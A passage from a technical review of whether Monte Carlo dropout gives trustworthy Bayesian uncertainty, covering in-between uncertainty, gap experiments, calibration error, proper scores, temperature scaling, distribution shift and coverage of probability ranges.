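The relative spread does fall if the dropout rate falls, and learning the rate is meant to make this happen. In Concrete Dropout's test on artificial data, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 as the data grew a thousandfold. By the formula, this narrows the relative spread by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. With that much more data, a posterior's standard deviation would typically fall by a factor of about 32, and matching that would take a dropout rate of about 0.001. These factors are only a rough guide, because networks with more layers can also reduce their spread by rearranging their weights. Osband and colleagues answer that learned rates improve the approximation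 in the long run, but that there is no guarantee of how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact inference.

The strict duplication argument therefore applies only when both the rate and the weight decay are fixed, which is common practice. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most applications set the rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or by grid search. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) used a rate of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 but 0.05 for ImageNet, where even 0.1 performed badly. By the ratio formula, this change makes the spread about 30% narrower. A narrower spread may be appropriate because ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, but the rate was changed to improve predictive performance, not to reflect the amount of model uncertainty.

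The spread also grows in proportion to the output. With 500 units and a dropout rate of 0.2, its standard deviation is 2.2% of the prediction. For a predicted temperature of 20 °C, that is 0.45 degrees, but if the same network were trained in kelvins, it would predict 293 K with a standard deviation of about 6.5 K. Verdoja and Kyrki found similar scaling in small networks with several layers, though they did not vary the number of examples in those tests. When they added a constant term to the last layer and trained the network on noisy data around a constant value, the constant term took on that value, the weights went to zero, and the spread vanished. Without the constant term, the same data produced a band whose width grew with the dropout rate.

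Classifiers have a related problem. Suppose an unfamiliar photograph hardly activates the last hidden layer, and dropout acts only there. The units then contribute little to the scores, so dropping them changes little. If the output layer has no constant term, every pass gives a probability near 0.5. The narrow range looks like firm evidence that half of such lesions are melanomas, even if the training set contained no similar lesions.

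### Is dropout Bayesian?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is "essentially non-Bayesian", whereas *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) describes dropout training with weight decay as "proper variational inference at no extra cost". They agree about the algorithm but disagree about how well a distribution must fit the posterior for the method to count as Bayesian.

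Le Folgoc and colleagues' main objection is that the design of dropout, not the data, determines the number and pattern of peaks in the dropout distribution. Suppose a network has two weights, and training sets them to 2 and 1. If dropout can remove each weight separately, the four possible settings are (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The true posterior may have a single narrow peak around (2, 1), in which case the other three settings fit the data badly. If the posterior has two peaks in unrelated places, dropout cannot put a point on each, because the two learned values determine all four points.

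They illustrate this with a curve built from ten fixed functions, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Dropout allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the fitted curve. None of them is the true curve, so the dropout distribution gives it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution is infinite, compared with 0.84 for the best normal distribution they fitted.

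This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A bell curve also gives zero probability to any exact setting of the weights. It differs from dropout only in having a positive density there, and Gal and Ghahramani's derivation replaces each point with a very narrow bell curve, which makes the density positive everywhere. More importantly, a masked network can make nearly correct predictions without having exactly the true weights.

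Their alternative interpretation, which is more damaging, treats dropout as a different model, in which every weight has a switch and the prior sets how often each switch is on. Bayesian inference would update the switches as well as the weights. If turning a switch off made the training data very unlikely, that switch would rarely be off under the posterior. Dropout instead fits one best value per weight and keeps drawing the switches from the prior, so learning never changes the switches' distribution. This is also why copying the dataset has no effect when the settings are fixed.

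Whether Monte Carlo dropout counts as Bayesian depends partly on how the word is defined, since a poor variational approximation is still a variational approximation. Users need to know whether the spread of the dropout passes behaves as the spread of a posterior would.

### Between two groups of examples

Foong and colleagues proved that in some networks the spread of dropout passes cannot show what the network does not know. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, where dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. In these networks, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the passes agree closely at two groups of training examples, they must also agree closely between those groups, even where there are no training examples.

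The proof is short. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, a), where a changes linearly with the input. Because the masks drop units independently, the variance of the output is a sum with one term per unit:

variance of output = Σ (variance of the unit's outgoing weight) × max(0, a)²

Each term is zero on one side and curves upward like half a parabola on the other. Adding such curves never produces a hump.

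The spread of dropout passes can be larger at the training examples than away from them, as in a network with one input x and two hidden units. One unit computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. If each hidden unit is dropped with probability 0.5 and the outputs of the remaining units are doubled, the variance of the network's output is x². With training examples at −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 1 at the examples and 0 halfway between them.

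The theorem depends only on the dropout family, so it holds for any prior, weight decay or training procedure. However, it applies to the output before softmax. A small change in the score changes the probability most when the score is near zero, so the range of probabilities can still widen between a group of melanomas and a group of moles. It need not widen between two groups of melanomas that both get high scores, even if the training data contain nothing between them.

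Foong and colleagues also tested whether the model itself caused the overconfidence. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two separate groups of points and compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with a Gaussian process, which gives the exact posterior for an infinitely wide version of the network. Both references showed clearly more uncertainty in the gap between the groups than at the data. Dropout showed no more uncertainty in the gap than at the data, so the overconfidence came from the approximation rather than the model.

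Deeper networks are more flexible. A dropout network with two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1. If the inputs also have dropout, no number of layers is enough, because the variance cannot be small at both of two inputs whose mean outputs are very different.

Training did not find the good solutions that the theorem allows. Between the groups, the Gaussian process often had about ten times the standard deviation of the dropout network, whatever the number of layers. At the groups, dropout was somewhat too uncertain. Foong and colleagues also started training from approximations that already had the right hump in their variance, and training removed the hump. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the objective, not just in the search for good weights.

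The consequences show up in active learning. Foong and colleagues used 11,934 measurements of ship propulsion systems, with 14 inputs each. They started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest variance. The table compares the final errors with those from adding 50 examples at random. A model that always predicted the mean would have an error near 1.

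| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, by variance | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, by variance | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third, but it tripled the error of the dropout network with one hidden layer. It helped the dropout network noticeably only with three layers. Choosing by dropout's variance kept adding examples from groups that had already been sampled heavily, because the spread there did not fall. The problem in the duplication argument therefore also occurs with real data. But Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the table does not show how often this happens.

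Standard benchmarks can easily miss such failures because they pick test examples at random, so most have training examples on every side. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Foong, Li and colleagues sorted each dataset by one input and held out the middle third. Networks with Gaussian weights did well on random splits but failed as badly as ordinary networks on two datasets with a gap. The linear version of the Laplace approximation avoided these failures. The paper did not test dropout on the gaps. Gal and Ghahramani's good regression results for dropout come from random splits, so they are no evidence that dropout would avoid these failures.

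### Curves with a gap in the data

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gave early evidence that the spread of dropout passes can be misleading. The team fitted networks to 20 noisy points with inputs between 0 and 1, leaving a gap between 0.6 and 0.8. In the gap, the average of the dropout passes went far outside the range of the data. The individual passes were spiky, and their spread fell almost to zero near the data. An ensemble trained on resampled data gave more sensible ranges. Osband and colleagues suggest that dropout only varies one fitted network locally, whereas separately trained networks can fit the data in different ways. They showed one example and acknowledge that some of the behaviour near the data might occur with any method that assumes constant noise.

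Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated this kind of test with 15, 50 and 150 points. They added noise to a wavy curve and left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. Their network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

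All three methods fitted the curve better as the number of points grew. The ranges of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow near the data and wide in the gap and beyond the edges. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. When Djupskås and colleagues increased the noise, the band became wider, but no wider in the gap than elsewhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance did not rise there.

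The weight-decay reply applies to part of this experiment. Djupskås and colleagues kept the weight decay at 0.0001 for every dataset size, although the derivation requires it to fall tenfold between 15 and 150 points, so their results do not fairly test whether the spread shrinks with more data. But the band is still flat at each dataset size, and a different weight decay would only mean a different prior. The three methods also did not share a prior, and the two networks used different activation functions, so the comparison by Foong and colleagues isolates the effect of dropout better. Djupskås and colleagues ask for further experiments before anyone rejects the method completely.

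Retraining from different random starts changed the fitted curve, especially where data were scarce, but not the shape of the band. Pooling the passes from several training runs widened the combined range in the gap and beyond the edges, much as in the Gaussian process. The resemblance was closer when the networks were trained without dropout, so most of the improvement seems to come from using an ensemble.

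These results seem to conflict with the carbon dioxide example of Gal and Ghahramani, where the dropout band grew with distance from the data. The variance formula for one hidden layer suggests that the band grew because the output of an active ReLU unit keeps growing as the input moves further out, so dropping that unit changes the prediction more. Such a band can widen beyond the edge of the data without widening in a gap between examples. Its width depends on the size of the units' outputs, which only sometimes increases with distance from the nearest example.

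### Comparison with a near-exact posterior

Researchers can compute a reliable reference for small curves, but these are very different from photographs. Izmailov and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, using their long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs as the reference. They measured agreement, the percentage of photographs for which a method and the reference predicted the same class. They also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the reference gives two classes 0.7 and 0.3 and another method gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

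| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Distance | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian weights | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
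| Cyclical stochastic gradient HMC | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |

The last two methods are samplers that use small batches of data to save time. The agreement and distance figures for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo compare one run with two others, so they show the best match anyone could expect. The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the reference than Gaussian weights did. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout, so it does not show how far dropout is from the posterior on photographs.

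The surprising results are in the last column, which averages over several kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at different strengths. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tied with cyclical sampling as the most accurate method on clean photographs, but it lost that advantage on damaged ones and did worse than a single ordinary network when the damage was severe. The cyclical sampler was also closer to the reference than Langevin dynamics but less accurate on damaged photographs.

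Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to those pixels therefore have no effect on the training loss, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise later brightens a corner pixel, each draw from the posterior multiplies it by a different random weight, which disturbs the prediction. Ordinary training avoids the problem because weight decay pushes the unused weights to zero. The problem also arises whenever new data break a linear relation that held between inputs in training. On CIFAR-10 photographs pixelated at the highest strength, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got 44% right, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

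Izmailov and colleagues reduced this failure with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles, though not on every kind of corrupted input. The original failure therefore comes largely from an unsuitable prior, whose effects exact inference preserved.

They count dropout among the methods that do well under distribution shift, because it stays close to ordinary training. The corner pixels show a drawback of this closeness. As in ordinary training, weight decay pushes unused weights to zero, and multiplying zero by a dropout mask still gives zero. The network therefore ignores the bright pixel, which protects its accuracy, but the pixel adds nothing to the spread of the passes. Passes from the exact posterior do disagree, as they should when the training data contain no information about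 that pixel.

### A poor posterior can still rank errors

Defenders of dropout can therefore argue that closeness to the posterior is the wrong standard. A user who wants to send the most doubtful photographs to a doctor only needs the spread to put all the photographs in a useful order, and that order would be the same if every range were three times too wide.

Some evidence supports dropout's measures of spread. In the comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, they picked out unfamiliar house numbers much better than chance. *Bayesian Neural Networks* describes a galaxy classifier that uses the mutual information between dropout passes to choose which images people should label next. Foong and colleagues accept that approximate methods have been useful for a range of tasks, but leave open how much of this usefulness comes from resembling the exact posterior.

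The average probability can explain some of the spread's success at finding errors. Suppose two photographs have average probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, and dropout gives both scores a standard deviation of 0.5. Near an average q, the standard deviation of the probability is roughly q(1 − q) times that of the score, so it is about 0.02 for the first photograph and 0.12 for the second. The spread correctly ranks the second photograph as more doubtful, but the average probabilities alone would have given the same order. A study should credit the spread with finding errors only if the spread finds more of them than the average probability does.

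## Are the average probabilities calibrated?

Even users who never look at a range rely on the average probability, so it should match observed frequencies. Researchers developed most calibration tests on ordinary networks, but the tests work the same way for an average over passes.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

The usual test of calibration sorts cases into bins by the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. The table compares each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, using invented results for 1,000 photographs of melanomas and harmless moles.

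| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the confidence. The points of a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Here they all lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident. The expected calibration error weights each gap by the bin's share of the cases:

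calibration error = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|

For the table this is 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points.

The test uses only the probability of the class the classifier names, so it can miss errors that matter to a doctor. Suppose a classifier gives 100 lesions a melanoma probability of 0.90, and 80 of them are melanomas. It gives another 100 lesions a melanoma probability of 0.10, and none of them is a melanoma. All 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.90, and 180 are correct, so the calibration error is zero even though both melanoma probabilities are ten percentage points too high.

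### Why researchers also report proper scores

The measured calibration error also depends on the bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two biases. Wide bins lower the measured error, because overconfident and underconfident cases in the same bin cancel out. Bins with few cases raise it, because the share correct varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.80 on 100 cases, the typical gap between its confidence and the share correct is about 3 percentage points. With 25 cases, it is about 6. This chance error is smaller for more accurate models, which can distort comparisons. In one group of image classifiers, the more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated, depending on the number of bins.

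A more basic problem is that a useless classifier can have a calibration error of zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that outputs the overall frequency of each class for every input. If 10% of lesions are melanomas, a model that gives every lesion a 0.10 probability of melanoma is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone find the melanomas.

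Proper scores avoid this problem. A score is proper if, on average, a forecaster gets the best result by stating the true probability. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the true probability is 0.3 and the classifier states q, the expected score is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest at q = 0.3. Log loss, the negative log-likelihood from earlier comparisons, is also proper. It is −log of the probability given to whatever happened.

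The next table compares three classifiers on 1,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. Two of the classifiers separate the same 200 suspicious lesions, including 80 of the melanomas, from the other 800. The calibration error here uses the melanoma probability instead of the confidence.

| Melanoma probability | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for every lesion | 0 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
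| 0.40 for the 200, 0.025 for the 800 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.228 |
| 0.70 for the 200, 0.005 for the 800 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.283 |

The constant classifier has a lower calibration error than the one with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.005. It does worse on both proper scores because they also reward separating likely melanomas from unlikely ones.

Proper scores have weaknesses too. They mix calibration with accuracy, so a poor score does not show which one is poor. Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can put too much emphasis on very small probabilities. For example, a single melanoma that was given a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total. The Brier score can put too little emphasis on them. Stating 0.001 instead of 0.01 for a disease that affects one patient in a hundred worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001. Studies therefore often report several measures.

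Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, object that averaging within bins can hide confident mistakes. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because one in 20 predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 are wrong. The objection matters when the classifier could have distinguished the mistakes from the correct predictions, as with the constant probability of 0.10.

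### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Concern about calibration grew after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared old and new image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, the five-layer LeNet had a calibration error of 4.9 points. The 110-layer ResNet was far more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5 points, and its confidence was well above its accuracy.

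Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its log loss by making its probabilities for them more extreme. In one training run, the log loss on test photographs got worse in the late stages while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was becoming less well calibrated even as it became more accurate. More layers, wider layers, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown that these changes caused it.

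Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T. At T = 2, scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19 instead of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The user picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 points. A more flexible method that learns a matrix of adjustments raised the error to 25.5 points because it overfitted the held-out examples.

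Later networks did not continue the trend. Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Some of the most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were also among the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling had removed any general overconfidence. Within a family, larger models were usually more accurate but slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones. The amount of data used for initial training made little difference. For one network, increasing it from 1.3 million to 300 million photographs left the calibration error at about 1.8 points. They suspect that the network's design matters most, though they infer this mainly by ruling out size and training data.

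Overconfidence is common but not inevitable. Some new models, such as fine-tuned language models, can still be badly overconfident. This variation matters for Monte Carlo dropout because averaging over passes changes a network's confidence whether or not it needs correcting.

### How averaging over passes changes confidence

MacKay's approximation for two classes shows how much averaging softens a probability. If the score has a mean of s and a variance of v over the passes, then

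average probability ≈ sigmoid( s / √(1 + πv/8) )

The small network with eight masks had a mean score of 1.0 and a variance of 1.5. The formula gives 0.69, close to the exact average of 0.68, while the ordinary network gave 0.73. Averaging works like temperature scaling with T = √(1 + πv/8), which is 1.26 here, except that each input has its own temperature. It softens the probabilities more for inputs whose scores vary more across passes. This is better than one shared temperature if the scores vary most where the network is least reliable.

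The softening is not guaranteed to be the right amount. In the example, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the temperature from 1.26 to 1.03. A badly overconfident network may need a much higher temperature than either.

Averaging can also cause underconfidence, most obviously when the individual passes are already calibrated. Suppose each pass has an average confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. When passes favour different classes, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence, perhaps to 0.76. Averaging also corrects some of their errors, which might raise the accuracy to 82%. The average is then underconfident by 6 percentage points. Similarly, a user who calibrates the ordinary network and then switches on dropout may soften the probabilities twice.

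The solution is to choose the temperature with dropout already on. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019), in *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, divide the scores by T in every pass, apply softmax and then average:

average probability = (1/N) Σ softmax(scores in pass i / T)

where N is the number of passes. They choose T by log loss on held-out examples. A value above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a value below 1 corrects underconfidence. They used 25 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer only. The table shows calibration errors in percentage points.

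| Photographs and network | Ordinary | Dropout | Ordinary, scaled | Dropout, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 29.6 | 24.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

Dropout alone removed less than half of the overconfidence, while temperature scaling alone removed most of it. Combining the two worked best for all three networks, but only by 0.9 to 3.2 points over scaling alone. These networks were unusually overconfident to begin with, so the gains may be smaller for other networks.

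Scaling can change the class predicted from the average probabilities, although Laves and colleagues state that it leaves accuracy unchanged. Their statement is true of each single pass. Suppose three passes give melanoma scores of 6, −2 and −2 relative to harmless mole. The average melanoma probability is 0.41 at T = 1 and 0.52 at T = 3, so the predicted class changes from harmless mole to melanoma. Such cases are probably rare, but they are a reason to recheck accuracy after scaling.

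Scaling the scores within each pass also changes the range of probabilities. At T = 2, the range from the ten melanoma passes narrows from 0.47–0.80 to 0.48–0.67, although the network has had no further training. When the passes are very confident, the range widens instead. For example, scores of 4 and 8 give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997 before scaling, and 0.88 and 0.98 after it. A temperature chosen to calibrate the average may therefore not give the range the right coverage.

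Laves and colleagues also propose an "uncertainty calibration error", which compares the entropy of the average prediction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the error rate. This is a questionable target because a calibrated two-class prediction of 0.90 has an entropy of 0.47 but is wrong only 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the scaled dropout network still had an uncertainty calibration error of 5.3 points when its ordinary calibration error was only 0.5 points. The entropy may still be useful for ranking cases. However, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020), which uses the same form of scaling, reports that average uncertainty, measured by unscaled entropy, hardly rose any further once more than half the images in a batch were unfamiliar.

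### Calibration under distribution shift

A temperature chosen on ordinary photographs may be wrong for blurred ones. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by damaging CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five strengths. They ran 128 dropout passes per photograph and used ensembles of ten networks. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points across all the damaged versions, and the upper quartile represents the harder cases. With many classes, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all classes.

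| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier score, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 0.754 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 0.723 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.667 |

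Every method got worse as the damage increased, but deep ensembles worsened least. Doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce their advantage. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones. Dropout throughout the network was better calibrated than temperature scaling, although the difference was small on the harder CIFAR-10 cases. Dropout in the last layer alone did not help on CIFAR-10.

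The ImageNet results show why proper scores should be reported alongside the calibration error. Dropout cut the ordinary network's median calibration error by more than half, but its Brier score and log loss were both worse. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better but separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the methods' settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have narrowed the gap in those scores.

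The ranking also varied between tasks. One test used data about clicks on online advertisements, with some input values randomly replaced to simulate shift. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7 to 11.3 points, while dropout lowered it to 8.5. The ensemble's error was 10.0. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a network with Gaussian weights did best, but this success did not carry over to larger image collections.

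These experiments used ResNets for the photographs. Minderer and colleagues found that the calibration of Vision Transformers declined more slowly on damaged ImageNet photographs, and that larger models usually withstood severe damage better. They also found that the network families best calibrated on clean photographs tended to stay best under shift. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such pattern when they compared calibration methods on the same type of network. So a user who expects distribution shift may gain as much from choosing a different network as from adding dropout to an old one.

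### A test with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues generated artificial data whose true probabilities they could calculate. With real photographs, researchers can compare a network's probabilities only with labels. Each artificial example was a point on a plane, and the two classes tended to lie at different distances from the centre. The classes overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 74% of the time.

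They compared six methods on training sets of 250 to 10,000 points:

- a deep ensemble of 20 networks;
- an ensemble with "conflictual loss", which biases different members towards different classes;
- an evidential network;
- Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 0.3 and 200 passes;
- a Gaussian process;
- a Dirichlet process mixture model, which also models how common each kind of input is.

All six methods gave probabilities reasonably close to the true ones where training points were plentiful, and more data brought them closer. At the outer edge, where training points were sparse, the methods were calibrated only if the true probabilities happened to match their extrapolations. Averages over the whole test set did not always reveal these errors, because few test points lay at the edge. The calibration measures were noisy and did not always rank the methods in the same order.

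The average uncertainty on test points fell or stayed constant as the training set grew, except in the evidential network, where it rose. For all six methods, the standard deviation roughly followed √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average probability, so it largely gave the same information as the average.

The methods differed most on points far from the training data. Nearly all the training points lay within about 20 or 30 of the centre, depending on the dataset, and Grefsrud and colleagues tested the methods on points at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. Most of the neural networks gave probabilities near certainty with almost no spread. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty, as it should when it has no relevant data. The mixture model also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 with more training data, perhaps because of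 numerical errors.

Far from the data, the scores of a ReLU network keep growing with distance. Even if two passes give very different scores, such as 20 and 40, softmax turns both into probabilities of almost 1. Replacing ReLU with the bounded tanh function sometimes made the ensembles and the evidential network more uncertain far from the data, but it did not clearly raise the uncertainty of Monte Carlo dropout.

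In another test, both classes had the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the evidential network could give the correct probability, but with almost no uncertainty. Only the mixture model gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty there.

Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from three simple datasets. Pixels have minimum and maximum values, so a photograph, unlike these points, cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. But the networks' uncertainty was already flat or falling at the edge of the ordinary test data, so the problem also occurs at less extreme distances.

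### Recent methods

Some recent methods calibrate the average probability and also try to make uncertainty higher for wrong answers than for right ones. An earlier approach trains a network to increase the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. This goal can conflict with calibration. If a group of predictions is right 60% of the time, calling them all certain meets the goal in 60% of cases and calling them all uncertain meets it in 40%, so training rewards certainty even though 40% of the predictions are wrong.

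In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) criticise this approach for treating slightly and extremely overconfident errors the same. They average passes through a network with Gaussian weights and define a curve that links confidence to uncertainty. Their training loss penalises confident errors and uncertain correct answers according to their distance from the curve. After training, they apply two temperatures, each to a different region of confidence and uncertainty. They report better uncertainty calibration on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions, including when data were scarce or some classes were rare. The loss still penalises correct answers for being uncertain, even though 60% of predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.60 should be correct.

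Gharoun and colleagues adjust the probabilities after training. They compare each case with similar held-out examples to judge whether the prediction is probably correct. If it is, they calibrate it with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated to observed probabilities; otherwise, they push its probabilities towards equal values for all classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced fewer confident errors than the isotonic and focal-loss baselines, with a competitive calibration error. The flattened probabilities are useful as a warning but not as estimates of risk. If half the flattened predictions are correct, a stated probability near 0.10 for each of ten classes is far too low for the predicted class.

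## Are the ranges themselves calibrated?

*Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* reports that Monte Carlo dropout gives "well-calibrated uncertainties". The measures it lists include accuracy, calibration error and the Brier score, but none of them shows whether a range contains the true probability. Checking this requires a coverage test, which is much harder to do.

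### One outcome per case

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with X-rays. A model predicts whether a bone will need a cast, and many scans get an average probability of 0.5. These scans might all be ambiguous, each with a true probability of 0.5. Or half might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly do not, but the model cannot tell them apart. The average is calibrated in both cases, because half the scans lead to a cast.

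Now suppose the passes for every scan run from 0.45 to 0.55. This range always contains the true probability if the scans are ambiguous, with true probabilities near 0.5, but never does if they are clear-cut, with true probabilities of 0 or 1. With one label per scan, the records look the same in both situations, however many scans the hospital collects. Testing coverage therefore requires known probabilities, several labels for the same scan, or further assumptions.

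### What a Bayesian 95% range promises

In the counting example, the uniform prior gives 95% coverage only as an average over true frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a particular true frequency, coverage can be quite different, as the table shows for ten trials.

| True frequency | Coverage of the 95% range |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 98% |

If the true frequency is 0.001, ten trials usually bring no events. The range then runs from 0.0023 to 0.28, which is just above the true frequency, and any event would move it further up. Such low frequencies are improbable under a uniform prior, so these misses hardly affect average coverage. But if this prior were used for a disease that affects one person in 1,000, the range from ten trials would always miss the true frequency.

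A poor approximation to the posterior also causes ranges to miss the truth. If its centre is right but its standard deviation is half what it should be, a nominal 95% range contains the truth only 67% of the time. Foong and colleagues often found that, between groups of training examples, dropout's standard deviation was about a tenth of a Gaussian process's. If the Gaussian process is right, dropout's nominal 95% range would contain the truth only about 16% of the time there.

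An alternative in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the prior by building ranges from the relative likelihood, which is the probability of the data under one candidate divided by their probability under the best candidate. With one unknown and a large sample, keeping every candidate whose relative likelihood is at least 0.147 gives about 95% coverage, whatever the true value is. After no events in ten trials, this range runs from 0 to 0.17, which includes 0.001. Searching all plausible settings of a neural network is infeasible, so Löhr and colleagues count training examples similar to the new input as if they were trials. The coverage result is not guaranteed to hold for this shortcut.

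### Counting coverage where the probabilities are known

With simulated data, it is possible to count how often the ranges contain the true probability. *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (2023) generated 100 two-class datasets from a known formula and computed 90% ranges with several methods. The ranges from Monte Carlo dropout contained the true probability only 67% of the time, with a standard error of 8 points. Dropout's calibration error was only 4 points, so someone who checked only the averages would have seen little wrong.

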